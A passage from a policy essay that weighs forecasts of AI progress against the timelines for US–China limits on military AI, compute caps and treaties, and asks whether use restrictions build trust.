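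Naam has the best evidence against the forecasts of rapid AI progress. He compared benchmark results with records of what AI agents had done inside two companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 to 41 times too high. He also found that the task length at OpenAI had grown much more slowly between June and October than the forecasters expected.

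That gap gives less time than it seems to if growth continues at the benchmark pace. Getting from 16-minute tasks to tasks that fill a 40-hour working week takes a little over seven doublings. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time on METR's tests at 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, AI systems would reach week-long tasks in the first half of 2029. If real work improves at half that pace, they would reach them in late 2031. A system that reliably did a week's work still could not replace a research team.

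The slower forecasts come from surveys. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming that it arrives at all, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. The experts saw a 25 per cent chance by 2039. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, that experts had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. For example, the median expert in the Institute's survey expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80 per cent success on METR's test by 2030, but Naam's chart shows a model already at four hours, one doubling short, in early 2026. These misses concern tests, though, and Naam argues that success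 on tests does not transfer neatly to research.

The table compares the earliest realistic date for each limit with three dates when AI might take over AI research. The middle date is roughly the one Naam's figures imply.

| Limit and earliest start | 2027 | Around 2030 | After 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China definition of human control, late 2027 | Late, still useful | In time | In time |
| Autonomous weapons instrument, end of 2028 | Late, still useful | In time, if states adopt it promptly | In time |
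| Cap on training runs that satellites can find, late 2027 | Probably too late | In time, though better algorithms will weaken it | In time, but with an arbitrary threshold |
| Full treaty like MIRI's, mid-2029 | Too late | Perhaps too late | In time, but with an outdated threshold |

For the use restrictions, the forecast dates for AGI matter mainly because better AI would tempt armed forces to automate more. The next crisis over Taiwan or Kashmir could come before AGI, so a government should want these rules soon whichever forecast it believes.

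If the fast forecast is right, no treaty will arrive in time. Lifland and colleagues would start with an industry-wide pause and negotiate during it. The Indian Express reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a voluntary slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI but not from Trump or Nvidia's Jensen Huang. In a loose precedent, the nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, and the pause lasted nearly three years before the Soviet Union resumed. A similar pause could last long enough to put a simple cap in place, but probably not a full treaty.

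Forecasts also change faster than diplomats can negotiate. In the first three months of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 likely. A Chinese official who believed these revisions might conclude that the most dangerous stage had begun. He might be reassured that Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for such a system, in which case the American lead would be short.

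### Do use restrictions build trust or use up effort?

Sullivan called the 2024 nuclear statement "a breaking of the seal" because it proved that the two governments could agree on something about AI. CNAS hopes that talks on military AI will lead to shared norms. Something like this may be happening, since Bessent says in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he expects the new dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before their release. Such testing concerns the work of AI laboratories much more directly than a rule about missiles does.

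The record since the 2024 opening is less encouraging. The American and Chinese governments held almost no talks on AI for well over a year afterwards. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs the AI centre at CSIS, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they thought the race was winner-takes-all. Bessent's defence of the Shenzhen understanding suggests that a government can offer use restrictions as proof of responsibility and then feel less pressure to accept harder limits.

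Events in the summer of 1963 support both views. The hotline agreement came in June and the test ban followed within two months, so a small step preceded a larger one. But once the fallout stopped, public protest against nuclear weapons faded and the arms race continued with underground testing.

Use restrictions also build the wrong kind of trust for a compute limit. Nobody inspects them, so complying with one for ten years would teach neither side how to check the other's data centres. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods would help more, because they oblige each government to learn what its own laboratories are doing and to share some of that with the other.

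Work on one kind of limit seems unlikely to take much effort away from the other, because they need different people. Military officers and arms control diplomats would work out what human control means, while engineers and trade officials would count chips. Both groups could start now. A cap on the largest visible training runs could follow as soon as the chip counts were good enough, and rules on laboratory research would come last.

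The two tracks compete for the leaders' attention. Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by late November, and The Straits Times expected a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Putting the Shenzhen promise in writing would be worth an hour of their time. If they had only one hour, I would rather they told their officials to start counting chips, because a year's delay in counting is harder to make up than a year's delay in writing down the promise.
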